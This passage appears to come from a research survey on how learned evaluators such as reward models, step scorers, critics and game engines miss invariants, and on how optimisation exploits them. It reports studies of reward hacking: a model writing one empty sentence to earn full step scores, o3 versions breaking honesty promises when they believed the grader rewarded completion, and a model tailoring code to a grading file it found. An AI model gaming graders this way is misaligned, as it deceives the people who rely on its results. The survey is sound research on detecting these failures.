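| Code and maths | With paraphrases | 84.9% | 69.1% | 16.6 points |

The repair carried over to changes the model had not trained on, but the smaller drops in accuracy make the benefit look larger than it was, because accuracy on the original pairs also fell. For difficult chat, this lower starting accuracy accounts for about half of the improvement in the drop. For safety, it accounts for all of it, because the repaired model was also less accurate on the changed pairs.

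Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores also had mixed results on paraphrases themselves. The drop caused by paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points for chat, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 for difficult chat, and it grew slightly for code and maths. The training may therefore have weakened the model's general reliance on surface features more than it taught the model what a paraphrase is.

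### Pairs that separate content from style

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train reward models on two kinds of artificial pair. In the first, a language model makes an answer better or worse in a single respect, such as factual accuracy, so that the reward model learns to notice the difference. In the second, two existing answers appear under an unrelated question and count as a tie. For example, two answers about sea animals are both useless under a question about tax, so the longer or better formatted one should get no advantage.

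For a tie, the loss is

−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the scores. It reaches its minimum of 0.693 when d is 0, so training now favours equal scores, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does not do.

Srivastava and colleagues recreated reWordBench, which was not yet public, and tested the method on changes it had not trained on. Their best model was more accurate than the comparison models on 21 of 23 changes, by up to 9.1 points on average. When an open model wrote the artificial pairs, accuracy on the changed inputs rose from 60.0% with standard training to 67.9%. Accuracy on the original inputs also rose, from 80.6% to 85.2%, so much of the gain came from better judgement overall. The new model still lost about 17 points when the inputs changed, compared with about 21 with standard training.

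Wang and colleagues kept the original pairs but changed the weight given to each. They estimated how increasing a pair's weight would affect accuracy on each part of RM-Bench, then chose weights intended to raise accuracy where style favored the wrong answer and lower it where style favored the right one. The first accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, and the second fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy changed little, from 66.9% to 66.4%.

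This shows that the same comparisons can produce a model that relies much less on style. But the weights were chosen using RM-Bench, so the result is not evidence that the repair extends to other changes. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was not used to choose the weights, fell by 1.4 points. A more detailed set of targets raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered it on RewardBench 2 by 4.3. The weights also worked for smaller and larger versions of Gemma 2 without recalculation, and partly for a Llama model, so they seem to reflect something about the data and not just one network.

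### Teaching judges to reject empty answers

To make judges reject empty responses, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and marked it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting model, Master-RM 7B, accepted almost none of the ten test responses, none of which had appeared in its training. It rejected punctuation and foreign words even though all the added examples were opening sentences. Its agreement with human graders stayed high (kappa 0.90).

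However, most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. Qwen2.5 7B, the model on which Master-RM 7B is based, accepted 12.6% of the empty responses. Multi-sub RM, which was trained on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, accepted 1.1%, and the added sentences reduced this to 0.1%. Their benefit is clearer in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

A fixed list of responses is also an easier test than a new search. Gupta and Joshi describe a different experiment, in which researchers trained judges to reject tokens found by an earlier search. A second search found new tokens that the repaired judges accepted 8.75–31% of the time. The method in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suppresses the internal features that become unusually active on altered inputs. It needs examples of the alteration to identify those features, so success on familiar alterations would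 not show that it works on new ones.

### Reasoning before giving a score

A reward model can also write out its reasoning before scoring, which gives it a chance to examine the content. *Think Twice* (2025) tests a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons in two rounds and reconsiders the answer in the second. This model scored 85.9 on RM-Bench, compared with 70.9 for a strong 70-billion-parameter model that outputs only a number. On the original RewardBench, the number-only model was slightly ahead, 95.1 to 92.1. Some smaller reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones, so writing out the reasoning is not enough by itself.

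Asking judges to reason did not reliably stop them from accepting empty answers. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. The average rate of wrong acceptances fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. The results also varied by subject. The larger model's rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of mixed questions but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on grade-school arithmetic.

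These judges had no special training in reasoning about answers, and reasoning models with that training might do better. But the result shows that a gain on RM-Bench doesn't necessarily carry over to empty answers.

### Surface features and fortresses

A reward model that changes its score when only the wording changes is relying partly on surface features. A material count in chess has a similar weakness, because it depends on which pieces are on the board and not on whether they can break through a fortress. But missing a fortress is a different error from failing a rewording test, where the score changes when it should stay the same.

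An evaluator can give equivalent inputs, such as the wrong-bishop ending and its mirror image, the same score and still miss the invariant in both. Conversely, a reward model might give higher scores to proofs with bold headings and still mark down every proof containing an error that no later step can repair.

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can give stable scores and still judge unreliably. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models for mathematics, one from Qwen and one from Skywork, in *Reward Under Attack*. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. But when they paired solutions with unrelated questions, the Qwen model's scores hardly changed, while the Skywork model's typically fell by about 0.8. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen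 model's scores fell sharply for some solutions but stayed high for many others, and the Skywork model's scores fell less overall.

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) found a similar split in an LLM that judges whether firms follow financial rules. The LLM handled paraphrases well, but on one rule its accuracy fell by 47 points when texts contained the right phrases without the practices behind them.

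Missed invariances and missed fortresses probably still share a cause. Reward models and learned chess evaluators are both trained to reduce their average error over a set of examples. Material usually predicts who will win, and length predicts the preferred answer somewhat better than chance. Each cue can therefore reduce average error even though it is sometimes wrong, and an exception affects training only as often as it appears in the data.

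The repairs are also similar in that each helped with familiar failures but left the system open to new ones. Self-play from fortress positions greatly improved AlphaZero's scores for familiar blockades but not for a new type. KataGo learned to handle familiar rings but lost to new ones. Judges learned to reject known empty phrases, but a new search found others that fooled them.

The main argument against a shared cause is that the tasks differ in what the evaluator must compute. The reward model that Wang and colleagues tested chose the correct answer 70.6% of the time when the styles matched, so it could often recognise correctness, but it gave style too much weight. In Riis's 20-heap Nim experiment, the network that saw only the current position did not learn to compute the invariant at all, even when trained on correct labels, so giving a misleading cue less weight would not have helped.

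A reward model also has a different target, because it learns a judge's preferences rather than a result fixed by rules. If the judge prefers longer answers, the model is predicting accurately when it scores them higher, even though we might want a different judge.

Reliance on convenient cues is therefore a plausible shared cause, but removing it may not be enough if the network also has to work out what can happen in every continuation. The paraphrase training in Wu and colleagues offers a small piece of evidence. It made scores more stable without extra training in finding mistakes, while accuracy on the original code and maths pairs fell slightly, from 86.6% to 84.9%. Although these pairs are not fortresses, more consistent scores did not by themselves make the model better at recognising correct answers.

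## Dead ends, false progress and optimisation against a reward model

The closest thing to a fortress in a language model's work is an unfinished attempt that can no longer succeed, however good its next steps look.

### Work that can no longer succeed

If the text a language model has written so far is the state and each new step is a move, a dead end is a set of unfinished states from which every allowed move either leads back into the set or ends in failure.

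A proof can reach a dead end by relying on a false premise. Suppose a proof starts from the premise that every prime number is odd. It follows that the sum of any two primes is even, which is false because 2 + 3 = 5. Each later line may follow from the one before, but no further line can repair the proof while it relies on that premise.

A program's design can also rule out success. Suppose a program must report the median (the middle value) of a list, but stores only how many numbers it has read and their total. The lists 1, 2, 6 and 3, 3, 3 both give a count of 3 and a total of 9, but their medians are 2 and 3. No later code that uses only the count and total can be right for both lists. A programmer could still add working error messages and a good interface.

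An agent, a language model that acts through tools, may keep trying to open a file it has no permission to read. It can also create a dead end by deleting the only copy of a file it needs. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProcessBench* that tool use often has irreversible effects like this, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem can often go back and correct its mistake.

### A chessboard without two corners

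The task is to use dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, to cover a chessboard whose two light corner squares have been removed. The board has 32 dark squares and 30 light ones. Every domino covers one of each colour, so there are always 2 more uncovered dark squares than light ones. A complete covering would need a difference of 0, so none exists.

A model that counts only the total number of squares might write that 62 is even, so 31 dominoes will fit, and start placing them. It can place 30, with four in each of the six complete rows and three in each of the two shorter ones. The invented scores in this table show how a scorer that rewards covered squares might judge the attempt.

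| Dominoes placed | Squares left | Dark minus light | Illustrative score | Chance of a covering |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 62 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 42 | 2 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 20 | 22 | 2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 0 |

The score rises with each domino placed, even though a full tiling was impossible from the start. Every placement is legal, and the only error is the claim that 31 dominoes will fit.

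The right score for the later steps depends on what the scorer is meant to measure. If it scores each placement in isolation, a high score is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the whole solution up to each step, so once there is a logical error, every longer version is also labelled wrong. A value function measures the chance of eventual success, which is zero if the model has to produce a covering. If the model only has to decide whether a covering exists, the chance can be above zero, because it could still use the colours to reach the correct answer after placing 30 dominoes.

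Existing process reward models differ in the same way. According to Tiwari and colleagues, Skywork's model estimates the chance of success after each step, while Qwen's looks for the first error.

### How well step scorers find errors

*ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 test cases in which a scorer must find the earliest error in a mathematical solution, if there is one. *PRMBench* (2025) tests finer distinctions, and *GPRM* (November 2026) still uses both.

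Many scorers recognise correct steps much more reliably than wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares five models on PRMBench. A scorer that called every step correct would get 100% on the correct steps and 0% on the wrong ones.

| Model | Correct steps recognised | Wrong steps recognised |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
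| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

They attribute the imbalance partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one mistake makes a solution wrong even if most of its steps are right. To correct for this, they trained a scorer to compare a right and a wrong next step after the same beginning, which reduced the share of wrong steps it accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%.

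Some false premises are easier to detect. Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question but left the solution unchanged, so all its calculations started from the wrong figures. The Qwen model's score fell by 0.85 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Skywork model's by 0.45.

Scores can also recover after a fatal error or change without any real progress. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows one scorer that could give high rewards after a fatal error and another whose score dropped at the error and stayed low, though only in two chosen examples. *EST-PRM* (2026) added redundant restatements and checks to solutions, which changed the step scores but not the final answer.

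None of this measures accuracy on early fatal errors. ProcessBench's main score combines errors at all positions with the recognition of correct solutions, and its labels do not record whether the solver could still have recovered. *MPBench* (2025), which includes images, separates its results by position. Accuracy on individual steps depended little on where the error was and sometimes improved later in the solution. This suggests that early errors are not much easier to catch, but the results don't distinguish fatal errors from repairable ones.

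Fan and colleagues had experts label 8,509 agent steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. A step counts as harmful if it repeats a failed action without changing strategy, or if it depends on an earlier error that the agent hasn't yet corrected. Yet experts judged 64.3% of the steps in failed attempts at one set of tool-use tasks to be correct, so an evaluator that averaged step scores could give a failed attempt a fairly good mark. Labels from three leading models of the time agreed with the final human labels on only 66.9–72.1% of steps. The models that Fan and colleagues tested as judges tended to give positive labels and had trouble telling harmless exploration from error.

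### Learned critics and sampled continuations

Some training methods use a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected final result if the current model continues from a partial answer. AlphaZero's value output is a similar estimate. PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, uses changes in the critic's estimate to assign credit to individual steps.

Researchers can check a critic by restarting the model from the same partial answer many times and counting how often it succeeds. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this with 256 continuations from each step, using a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the measured success rate. The critic's accuracy rose slowly to 65%, while the paper's own method, which averages a few fresh continuations (nine by default), was correct 70–90%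 of the time.

The critic often gave high values to states from which the model almost never succeeded. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps only a little more often than chance. A standard measure, the share of variation in results that the critic explains, was 0.7–0.9 despite these problems. A critic can score well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it doesn't detect when a particular solution goes wrong.

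Fresh continuations always give the right value in a true dead end, because they all fail. But a run of failures does not prove that the state is a dead end. If each continuation has a 10% chance of success, nine continuations will all fail 39% of the time.

*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared a critic with a simpler estimate that gives every state in every attempt at a problem that problem's average reward. On about 5,000 partial solutions, the critic's average error was 0.161 and the simple estimate's was 0.164. Each reference value came from only 20 continuations, so sampling noise accounts for part of both errors, but it does not explain why the critic's values were nearly identical to the simple averages.

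Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trace this flatness partly to the loss. If the only reward R comes at the end, every position in an answer has the same target. For values v₁ to v_T with mean v̄, the loss is

(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any change in value within the answer. Suppose a solution starts well but then has a fatal error and gets R = 0. Values of 0.9 before the error and 0.1 after it give an average loss of 0.41, while a constant value of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25.

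With enough continuations from each state, the true values would still give the lowest loss, since the mean minimises squared error. In practice, the same partial answer rarely appears twice in training, and neighbouring states differ by a single token (a word or part of one). Li and colleagues applied the loss at only three widely spaced positions per answer. This reduced the critic's squared error by 36% at the point 30% of the way through the answers, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%.

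Other results suggest these failures are not inevitable. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that critics that reason in text before estimating a value had much lower errors than ordinary critics, and that their errors fell as the models grew. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) found that a linear boundary in a model's internal activations, taken before it began to reason, could nearly separate the questions it would solve from those it would not. A network may therefore contain information about likely failure that its critic's output does not reflect.

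The damage also depends on how training uses the estimate. *Le Critique* (2026) explains that if a critic only supplies the baseline that training subtracts from a correct final reward, its errors make learning noisier but do not change the expected direction of the update. An error in the reward itself, however, changes what the model learns to do.

### One overrated answer in a thousand

Best-of-n selection generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than every correct answer. The chance of meeting at least one such answer is

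1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63.2% for n = 1,000. If half of all answers are correct and the scorer makes no other mistakes, the results are:

| Answers generated | Chance of at least one overrated answer | Chance that the selected answer is correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer helps a great deal when there are only a few to choose from. With 1,000 answers, it does worse than choosing at random, even though the scorer misjudges only one answer in 1,000. A developer who checked the scorer on 1,000 random answers would have a 37% chance of seeing no errors.

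*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If two scorers differ only in the true quality of the answers they rank in the top fraction δ, the expected quality of the answers they select from n samples differs by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fault in the top 0.1% therefore has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

They also looked for such faults in real reward models. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. One model's accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. Harmful selection was uncommon over the range they tested, but they had only 32 answers per question, and a set that small would contain a one-in-1,000 answer only about 3% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which combinations would fail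 about as well as their new measure did, so standard benchmarks are still useful for finding the more common faults.

If the scorer can only accept or reject an answer, overrated answers tie with correct ones, and accuracy levels off instead of collapsing. Agrawal and colleagues show that, for a scorer that accepts every correct answer and a fraction α of wrong ones, accuracy approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

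where p is the share of correct answers. With p = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the limit is 53%, however many answers the model generates. Rejecting some correct answers only means that the model needs more attempts.

Reinforcement learning favours overrated answers too. In an idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The reward is r, and a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. If the one-in-1,000 answer scores 1 point more than all the others and β is 0.1, its weight grows about 22,000-fold relative to theirs, and its probability rises from 0.1% to 96%. The policy exploits the reward model's errors as an adversarial policy exploits a Go program's, although nobody intended to train an attacker.

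### Overoptimisation since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect systematically. A large "gold" reward model took the place of human judges and labelled the data for training smaller proxy models. The researchers then optimised against a proxy and recorded both scores. The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, they fitted the gold score with

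R = αd − βd²

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved from the original model's answers. The fitted constants α and β depend on the proxy and its training data, and the score peaks at d = α/2β.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much additional comparison data helps. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per question. The best gold score grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M fitted almost as well, but both fitted far better than growth with M or √M.

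A gold model is still a learned evaluator. If it misses the same invariant as the proxy, optimisation can lead to answers that both models overrate, and the experiment will record an improvement. Checking against correct answers avoids this problem. On grade-school mathematics, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. With a penalty on answers unlike the reward model's usual inputs, accuracy kept rising.

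Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using only step scores as rewards. With a Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. On new problems, training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording the trained model's solutions lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

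With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a scorer that checks for the first wrong step doesn't penalise it, even though it makes no progress on the problem. The starting model was small and found the problems very hard, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger model might have found real solutions before it found the empty sentence.

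In these experiments, the model could find high-scoring answers by trial and error, without knowing anything about the scorer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also act on beliefs about what a grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy was trained on documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other was trained on documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

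The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. At least on this task, the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

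An evaluator that misses an invariant rewards particular bad answers, but a model that optimises for its grader's approval can look for new blind spots whenever the grader changes. The experiment used artificial beliefs and unreleased versions of one model, and the trend varied between tasks, so it doesn't show how often released models behave this way.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

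The rules of chess determine which moves are legal from every position, but a language model can usually retract a premise, redesign a program or start again. Whether it does depends on its training. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that late in a long, incorrect solution, further reasoning rarely reverses the early error and tends to extend it. This is a finding about model behaviour, and a different model might recover from the same text. The comparison with chess is stronger when an agent has done something irreversible or when the task is impossible, as with the chessboard.

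Text also has no equivalent of a tablebase. If 256 continuations all fail, an invariant may make success impossible, or the problem may be too hard for that model and a stronger one might succeed from the same point. Human labels identify errors more directly, but annotators sometimes disagree. In AgentProcessBench, two experts gave the same label to 89.1% of steps.

Finally, a dead end, unlike a fortress, does not depend on a defender who keeps finding the right replies. In this respect it is closer to a chess position that one side cannot win even with the opponent's help. Once the allowed steps and the goal are stated formally, a dead end should therefore be easier to prove than a fortress, because a checker does not have to find a defence.

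### Rewards from tests and proof checkers

One reply is that developers don't need a learned reward for mathematics and programming. A proof checker would reject the argument about primes because the argument assumes without proof that every prime is odd. A program can check whether dominoes cover a board, and confident writing doesn't affect the result. With such a reward, a mistaken critic may slow training, but it cannot make a failed attempt count as a success.

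This removes the problem only for the property the program checks. Many mathematical rewards check only the final answer. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers contained faulty steps on the easiest set of problems, and 51.8% did on the hardest. Training on final answers would reward all of these faulty solutions. Step scorers can have the same weakness if their labels record how often sampled continuations reach the right answer. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a scorer trained on such labels averaged only 27.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench.

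Software tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. The program that stores a count and a total could return the mean instead of the median and still pass a test on the list 1, 2, 3, where both are 2. A test on 1, 2, 6 would expose the error. A full proof would cover every list, but it requires a correct formal statement of the task. A proof checker would accept the theorem "if every prime is odd, then the sum of any two primes is even", which is true but doesn't prove that the sum of any two primes is even.

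A model may also be able to see the test. Højmark and colleagues show a selected example in which a version of o3 found a grading file in its workspace and added unrelated text-processing code because the file checked for it. The test ran as written, but it rewarded code the user had not asked for.

Even a perfect checker may give no useful feedback until the work is finished. On a chessboard missing two opposite corners, a checker for domino coverings would reject every attempt. If training compares each attempt's reward with the group average, every difference would be zero, and the model would learn nothing about why its attempts fail. To reward the argument about colours, the developer must also let the model submit a proof that no covering exists.

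## Tests that can expose a missed invariant

A checker can reject a wrong answer only if somebody has stated the task formally. For most chess positions, legal cases and essays, nobody knows the true value. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and one way around it is to compare several outputs of the same program with each other.

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output should change when its input changes. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates this with a program that computes factorials. If the program returns r for n!, it should return r × (n + 1) for (n + 1)!. If it returns 5,040 for 7! and 40,230 for 8!, at least one of them must be wrong, because 5,040 × 8 is 40,320. A tester can find the mistake without knowing either factorial.

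In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr describe tests based on rules of the form "if some inputs satisfy a condition P, their true values must satisfy a condition Q." If a model's outputs break Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. For example, a forecaster must be wrong somewhere if it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of getting through the group stage.

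### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri and his co-authors tested Leela with four relations. Leela searched 400 nodes for each position and scored it from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Each relation pairs two positions whose scores should agree, or nearly agree if the second position is reached by playing a recommended move from the first.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
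|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' pieces | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but a difference of 0.5 is half the distance from a draw to a win. The first row has the highest rates partly because it shows the largest difference among several versions of each board. Some contradictions were also playing mistakes. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now give checkmate.

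Eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to make the contradiction larger, found contradictions more efficiently than random sampling. With 1,600 nodes per position, the difference exceeded 0.5 in 0.05% of cases for random boards and in 0.2–0.5% of cases across three runs of the genetic algorithm.

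The same paper tested two OpenAI language models of the time on 380 questions about future events. The table gives the share of questions with a strong contradiction, meaning one that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Relation | Questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
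| Sports records and running totals move in one direction | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse than it is because its measure takes a square root, which turns a gap of 0.04 between the two sides of the equation into 0.2.

Reducing one kind of contradiction did not reduce the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, the contradiction rate for opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the rate for rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the rate for the last relation rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. With so few questions, these increases could be due to chance.

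One test of legal decisions gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, along with ten altered versions of each. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it when the record was made worse. Another test used 500 court cases and a smaller model that predicts human rights violations. Rewording a random fact rarely changed this model's verdict, but rewording the fact it weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts.

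### Stockfish and the order of its moves

A contradiction proves a score is wrong, but the cause may be trivial. *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García, 2023) applied similar relations to Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every relation. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) reproduced these results and then changed the conditions.

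The original tests used searches of only 10 plies, and many of the positions were random or came from checkmate puzzles. Swapping the two sides changed the score by more than a whole pawn in 10.48% of positions. Deeper search alone did not help. But on 21,000 positions from real games, searched to 20 plies, reflecting the board hardly ever changed the score by more than 0.3 pawns.

Martin and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the order in which Stockfish lists legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, so alpha-beta pruning skips different branches and a shallow search can return a different score. When they made Stockfish list both boards' moves in matching order, 95.4% of the differences on random positions and about 64% of those on positions from real games disappeared at 10 plies. At 20 plies, matching the order removed few differences completely, but it reduced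 about half of them to less than 0.4.

They call this "a feature, not a bug", because matching the order would take time without making Stockfish stronger. At least one of the two scores is still inaccurate, but a tester looking for a missed invariant would first have to rule out this kind of noise, for example by repeating the test at several search depths. In 200 positions from real games, Martin and colleagues always found a depth beyond which the contradictions stopped.

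### Two stones that should not matter

In Go, a stone placed deep inside territory that one player already controls usually changes nothing. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one such stone, or one of each colour, to positions from 99 games. They looked for altered positions where a program's estimate of the winning chances was badly wrong, or where it chose a losing move it had not chosen before.

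In one example, KataGo with 50 search simulations plays a move that captures a large white group. After the researchers add two stones elsewhere, it saves four of its own stones instead and lets the group live.

An attack that adds stones to the board found bad moves by KataGo's network without search in 55% of games using one stone, and in 82% using up to two. A bad move here is one that lowers the winning chance by at least 70 percentage points. When KataGo used 50 simulations per move and the threshold was 50 points, the attack found a bad move in 68% of 19 self-play games.

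These percentages are the share of games in which the search found at least one failure, not the share of positions that KataGo misjudges. Each game has about 600,000 possible altered positions on average. In the 70-point test, the attack ran KataGo's network on about 232,000 positions per game.

The test also needs a way to check that the added stones are meaningless. Lan and colleagues used KataGo's large network with 800 simulations as an examiner and required its estimate to change by no more than 10 points. Three amateur players then checked 100 examples and quickly agreed that the stones were meaningless in 90% of them. The players could confirm every bad move made by a network without search, but only 70% of those made by programs with search. An error shared by the examiner and the program under test would go unnoticed, and in this study both could come from the KataGo family.

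Some failures depended more on the order of play than on the stones themselves. KataGo's network receives recent moves as input, and an added stone becomes the latest move. When the researchers averaged the network's move probabilities over two different orders of the same moves, the success rate of adding a single stone fell from 84% to 58% on the self-play games.

### Chess symmetries and language models

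Language models read a chess position as text, usually in a notation that lists the board row by row. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of equivalent positions, with 500 pairs for each type of change between the two positions, and asked for scores in hundredths of a pawn. For the geometric changes, they kept only pairs that Stockfish scored almost the same. They counted a model as consistent on a pair if its two scores were within three pawns of each other.

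Every model failed when the researchers rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees. The share of consistent results ranged from 1.6% for DeepSeek Chat to 10.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models often refused to score the rotated positions. In 818 of their 1,367 refusals, they said that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. They refused only 355 times on the same positions before rotation. Much of the failure therefore came from misreading the text, before the models got as far as evaluating the positions.

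Other changes caused fewer problems. When a plain-English list of the pieces replaced the notation, 54.2% to 97.4% of pairs were consistent. Across colour swaps, left–right reflections and this change of format, 13.0% to 40.9% of the pairs with two ordinary scores still had scores more than three pawns apart, depending on the model.

Averages can hide such failures. On rotated boards, GPT-5.1 had an average gap of 25 pawns across 366 pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average gap of only 6 pawns across 48 pairs. The pair counts differ because the averages leave out refusals and scores that indicate a forced checkmate. Hu and colleagues recommend reporting the outcome of every query. All six models date from 2025, and five answered without reasoning first.

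### Why a consistent evaluator can still be wrong

Write f(x) for an evaluator's score, V(x) for the true value and e(x) = f(x) − V(x) for the error. If x and x′ have the same true value, then

f(x) − f(x′) = e(x) − e(x′)

The test measures only the difference between the two errors. If they are equal, they cancel, however large they are.

A material count scores the wrong-bishop ending as +4, although the correct score is 0. It gives the same score to the mirror image, and after any forced or recommended move that keeps the bishop and pawn on the board. Swapping the two sides turns +4 into −4, as it should. The material count therefore passes all of these tests, and so would an evaluator that scored every chess position as 0. Searching deeper doesn't help either, because in a fortress the scores of two equivalent positions can converge to the same wrong number.

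A relation can expose a missed invariant only if it compares a position that has the invariant with one that lacks it. If we shift White's bishop one square sideways, it stands on a dark square and can attack h8, so White normally wins and the score should rise. A material count gives +4 for both positions, so it must be wrong about at least one. The tester doesn't need a tablebase for this, but must already know the invariant.

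Consistency can still be an indirect sign. With rotation excluded, Hu and colleagues' six models ranked in the same order for consistency as for agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two were swapped. Six models are too few to show how general this is.

### Random samples, adversaries and flat scores

Four other kinds of test need more than a known relation, but each can find errors that consistency tests miss.

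| Test | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random states against an oracle | An exact solver | Misses rare errors and cannot cover games too large to solve |
| Search by a trained adversary | Many runs of the evaluator and a trusted way to tell when it is wrong | Doesn't show how common an error is |
| Scores that stay high without rising | A search that can run to different depths | Also flags some won positions |
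| Probes of internal activations | Access to the network and labelled examples | May find information that the score ignores |

Comparison with an oracle gives an actual error rate, as in the Chomp experiment where a program that played perfectly from the start missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions. It works much less well for rare errors. If an evaluator misjudges a fraction p of all states, the chance that n random states contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For one error in 10,000 states, this gives:

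| Random states tested | Chance of finding no error |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 3,000 | 74.1% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% |

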